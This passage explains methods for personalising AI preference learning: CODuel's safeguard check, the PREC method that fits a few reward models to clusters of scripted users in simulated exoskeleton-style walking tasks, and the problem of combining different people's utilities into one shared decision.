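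As a safeguard, CODuel also checks after each session whether the population model has been predicting students' choices better than a model that learns about each student separately, and uses the population model only if it has. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, this check kept CODuel's regret within 1% of learning from scratch. Without it, regret was 13% higher. But the check averages over past users, so it could pass while the model still served a small minority badly. Among the eight new types of student, scores ranged from 29 for someone retaking a failed course to 61 for a history student.

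The invented users in the tests of the reward-feature model came from the same distribution as the raters, so the tests don't show whether the model transfers to new groups. Holding out a whole country or age group of real people would test this better.

### A few models for many people

Some developers may not want a separate model for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons that help people walk. In the United States these are medical devices whose software needs validation, and validating a different policy for every patient would be a heavy burden.

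The PREC method learns a small number of reward models, with the number set by the developer. It first learns a shared description of movement from recordings, without using anyone's preferences. It then repeats two steps. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their judgments, and it refits each reward model mainly to the users assigned to it. Users assigned to other reward models still have a small influence on the fit, so that a reward model with only a few users doesn't fit those users' mistakes too closely.

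The researchers tested it on simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Three or five reward models generally worked better for these users than one pooled model, 30 separate ones, or an adapted version of variational preference learning. This was true for the average user and for the worst-off 30%, and mostly remained true when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. With so few labels per person, using labels from similar people helped more than fitting a model to each person alone. The advantage over separate models might shrink or disappear if each person supplied thousands of labels.

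Using scripted users also avoids two difficulties that would arise with real people. First, all 30 scripted users called a clip good when it scored above 0.5 on their own scale, but real people may have different standards for "good", as they do for "hot". Second, the researchers could average the users' satisfaction because they had put everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1. They also report the geometric mean, which depends less on a shared scale because multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which policy has the highest geometric mean, though moving that person's zero can.

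### Decisions that personal models leave open

Suppose the cook now has a perfect model of each of the 100 diners but has to make one dish for all of them. She has recovered the table of utilities she started with, but no diner's model shows how to put different diners' utilities on a common scale, so she can't add them up. Chatbots also face decisions like this, for example when a family shares one assistant or a company sets a rule about which requests to refuse.

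Even a fully personalised service needs a default for people who haven't told it anything yet. The mean preference is for mild food, but most newcomers would rather have hot food. Asking them a question first only shortens the time the default matters, and some people will never answer.

Still, separate models give her much more information than a pooled score does. She can see the 60–40 split, and that the 40 care about heat as much as freshness. She can then apply a majority vote, the equal-range rule or any of the other rules and see which diners each one disappoints.
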